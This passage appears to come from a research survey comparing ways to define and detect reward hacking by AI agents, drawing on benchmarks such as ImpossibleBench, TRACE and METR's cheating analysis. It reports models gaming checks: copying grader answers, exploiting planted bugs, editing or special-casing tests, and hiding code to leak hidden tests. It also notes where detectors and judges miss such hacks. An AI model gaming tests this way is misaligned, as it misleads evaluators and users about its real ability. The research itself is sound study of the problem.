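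Another approach is to report the act and the outcome separately. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which an agent has to find certain record numbers in a large log file. OpenAI's o3 found a file of answers meant for the grader and copied them in two steps, while the honest method takes about eight. The run counts as both correct and an exploit. This avoids having to decide how much a copied correct answer is worth, which was the difficulty with penalising copied fixes.

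Thaman's rules flagged between 0 and 13.9 per cent of runs, depending on the model. A manual check of 50 flagged runs found three false alarms, all from agents that had listed a folder without using the answers in it. A check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits, but with a sample that size, up to about 6 per cent of unflagged runs could still contain them, which isn't small compared with the rates the benchmark reports. Thaman also warns that the rules may not catch new exploits.

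Different people applying a good list of forbidden acts will reach the same verdict, but the list covers only acts its author thought of. For example, an agent could copy an official fix from a project's Git history in every run without breaking either of Gomez's rules, though Ludwig and colleagues count this as cheating.

### Planting the exploit

Researchers can plant exploits themselves instead of trying to anticipate every one. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) does this in text games such as Wordle and Sudoku by giving the agent a simulated file system that contains a planted shortcut. In single-player games, the shortcut is either a bug in the game's code or a hidden file containing the solution. In two-player games, it is a file that lets the agent read or alter its opponent's instructions.

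For each planted hack, a function takes the agent's current observation and action and returns 1 if the action triggers the hack and 0 otherwise. This function is almost a Markov reward. Multiplied by −1, it would penalize one forbidden act, so the designers have in effect written down a small part of a true reward. They can do this because they know exactly where the hack is.

Each trial consisted of three games in a row and counted as hacked if the agent triggered a planted exploit in any of them. Twelve models hacked an average of 17.2 per cent of trials. The rate varied by shortcut, from 3.8 per cent for altering the opponent's instructions to 34.8 per cent for exploiting a bug. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited bugs in 28 per cent of trials, so a model that ignores one kind of shortcut may well use another.

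The detector proves that the agent opened the file, but not that opening it was cheating. The instructions were to follow the rules of the game and didn't mention other files. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity, and that a weaker model may trigger a bug by accident. They think most of the hacks were deliberate, because some models stated the rules in their reasoning before breaking them, and because a model that had hacked one Wordle game almost always hacked later ones. The repetition is good evidence that models used the shortcut on purpose, but it doesn't show why a particular agent first opened the file.

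The method also covers only the planted exploits. If an agent won by using a bug the designers didn't know about, the method would count the win as honest. Roth and colleagues therefore assume that the original game has no exploitable bugs, and they say their approach doesn't suit complex environments that already contain some. Most software projects probably contain such bugs.

### Tests that contradict the request

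Evaluators can catch unplanned exploits by making honest success impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests of existing coding benchmarks so that they conflict with the written task. The "one-off" version changes a single expected answer. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds another that expects a different answer for the same input. The agent is told to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong. An agent that passes anyway has either changed the tests or written a program that doesn't follow the task.

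Suppose the test for IX in the Roman-numeral task wrongly expects 10. A correct converter then passes nine of the ten tests. An agent can pass all ten by adding a special case for IX, but its program then converts only 3,998 of the 3,999 numerals correctly. The proxy rises from 0.9 to 1, while the true reward falls slightly if it is the share of numerals converted correctly, or from 1 to 0 if it is all-or-nothing. Both cases are reversals under Skalse and colleagues' definition, so the contradictory test removes the need to choose between these two true rewards.

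This works only if the agent would otherwise have submitted a correct converter. If its honest attempt would have failed too, the all-or-nothing reward stays at 0, but Zhong and colleagues still count the pass as cheating.

GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 per cent of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, stricter instructions reduced its pass rate from 92 to 1 per cent. The loosest instructions told the agent to follow the written task and to pass all the tests. No program can do both, so an agent that passes has obeyed one instruction by breaking another. The method therefore works only when the request clearly ranks the written task above the tests, and ordinary requests to a coding agent often don't do this.

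Zhong and colleagues describe every pass as unambiguous cheating, which is true with few exceptions. A language model wrote the altered tests, and for SWE-bench the researchers discarded any that either the official fix or the unchanged project could pass. This confirms that one correct solution fails the altered test, but a different correct solution might still pass it. They did not check the LiveCodeBench tests this way because LiveCodeBench lacks standard solutions. When they hid the tests, the pass rate fell almost to zero. The few agents that still passed could not have tailored their code to tests they had never seen, and most seem to have written programs that handled unexpected cases.

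Even a clear departure from the task can be an honest mistake. One task was to stop the web framework Django from using two outdated option names, but the altered test required the old name to take priority when a user supplied both the old and new names. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that gave the old name priority and said it was preserving backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

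### Giving a judge a description

Impossible tasks are also useful for testing judges, because a pass almost always means the model cheated. Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to look for cheating in these runs. The judges caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on LiveCodeBench, but only 42 to 65 per cent on SWE-bench, where the programs span many files. One judge accepted the backward-compatibility argument.

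*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a larger test for judges released in January. It contains 517 records of simulated coding sessions, of which 249 are harmless and the rest contain hacks from 54 categories. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the sessions, and software engineers reviewed them.

The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45 per cent when it read each session separately and 63 per cent when it could compare several. The score is the average of the F1 scores for hacked and harmless sessions, so missed hacks and false alarms both lower it. If the two kinds of session were equally common, flipping a coin would score about 50 per cent.

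Judges did better when the group contained more harmless sessions, presumably because these showed what normal work looks like. This is loosely similar to Laidlaw and colleagues' use of a base policy, which also treats ordinary behaviour as the standard. But the judges have no returns to compare, so they have to decide for themselves which departures from normal work are bad.

The engineers agreed fairly well about which sessions contained hacks, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance). But they rejected about a fifth of the generated sessions, more often in subjective categories such as making code needlessly complex to meet a target. Deshpande and colleagues may therefore have fewer borderline cases than a judge would see in real work, which makes the low scores more worrying.

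A judge also needs a description of hacking, which is hard to write without gaps or overlaps. Gomez's instructions to the judge list returning specific outputs for known test inputs as true reward hacking. They list recognising test patterns and returning precomputed answers as heuristics, which may be legitimate. The special-cased Roman-numeral function arguably fits both descriptions. A judge would probably call it a hack, because the instructions later count hard-coding as hacking. It is much less clear how the judge should classify a program that recognises a common type of input and returns a stored answer.

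A broader description of hacking catches more cases but can also misclassify poor style as hacking. The categories in TRACE include flooding the code with comments and adding type hints to game a quality check. These may well be hacks when a grader rewards them, but an agent that explains too much could write the same comments.

### What the evaluator wanted to measure

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation defines cheating by the evaluator's intent. A model can cheat without breaking an explicit rule, and it doesn't matter whether the model understood, or should have understood, that its solution was unwelcome. The center uses this definition because an unintended solution can stop the evaluation from measuring what it was built to measure. The score may then be a poor predictor of performance elsewhere, and a model that respects the intent of the task is at a disadvantage.

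For example, NIST reports that Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15 per cent. Under a definition based on intent, this is hacking even if nobody had told the models not to search. Copying a bug fix is also hacking, because a copy doesn't show whether the model can repair the bug unaided. The definition doesn't require ranking a copied fix below an unfixed bug.

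However, the definition is designed for evaluations. NIST treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of a user's instructions as a separate issue, so the definition doesn't directly cover an agent that deletes tests in someone's project. The definition also applies only when the evaluator's intentions cover the case, so it doesn't help classify the table of all 3,999 numerals if the evaluator has no view on it.

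Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues call an action a hack if the developers or users didn't intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. This definition also works outside formal evaluations, provided there is some score. It keeps the proxy but replaces the true reward with a yes-or-no question about whether people intended the action.

Identifying a hack sometimes requires more than one run. In one experimental setting, a customer-service agent should end every conversation by sharing a link where the customer can leave a rating. The researchers measure how much more often the agent withholds the link from angry customers than from friendly ones. An agent may leave out the link once by mistake, so a single conversation can't establish the hack. For a similar reason, the definition of a hackable pair compares policies instead of single runs.

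### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even when evaluators have labelled the cheating, they still have to decide what to do with it, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It counted as cheating any run in which the model improved its result by exploiting a bug in the evaluation or using a strategy the task disallowed. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. Besides scoring these runs as failures and as successes, METR calculated the time horizon without them:

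| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the runs with cheating as failures puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer. But this treats the model as unable to do any task on which it cheated, which is probably too harsh, since Opus 4.8 could apparently solve many of the SWE-bench Pro problems for which it had copied the fix. Counting those runs as successes wrongly credits the model with programming skill for finding a flaw in the evaluation.

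Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have done about as well on the tasks where it cheated as on comparable ones where it didn't. It also leaves METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating the time horizon, which is why the interval is so wide.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. Better detection of cheating would help only partly, because even if everyone agreed on which runs to label as cheating, the labels wouldn't show how well the model would have done without it. The formal definitions have the same gap when they depend on someone supplying an honest policy for comparison.

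### Four cases compared

The table applies four approaches to cases that researchers have encountered. In the last case, the agent writes a correct program and then edits a faulty test so that the program passes. An asterisk marks a verdict that comes from applying the definition to the case, and the other verdicts come from the studies.

| Case | Formal definitions | Held-out tests | Act-based list | Judge with a description |
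|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special-casing an unsolved problem | A hack only if an honest failure is worth more* | Hack: Codex's lookup-table compiler failed every held-out test | Hack (Gomez) | Hack (Gomez) |
| Recovering the reference fix | Not a hack, unless a copied fix is worth less than an unfixed bug* | Not a hack, because the fix passes* | Not on Gomez's list*; Thaman's rules flagged a similar case | Cheating, when the judge reads the whole run (Ludwig and colleagues) |
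| A heuristic that passes most tests | Depends on what the agent would have submitted otherwise* | Mixed: of six heuristics from Claude Code that passed the visible tests, three failed a held-out test | Not a hack (Gomez) | Separate label, "heuristic" (Gomez) |
| Editing a test that rejects a valid answer | Not a hack if correctness is the true reward* | Hack, if the held-out tests have the same fault* | Hack (Gomez) | Usually not a hack when the judge sees only the final program (Gomez) |
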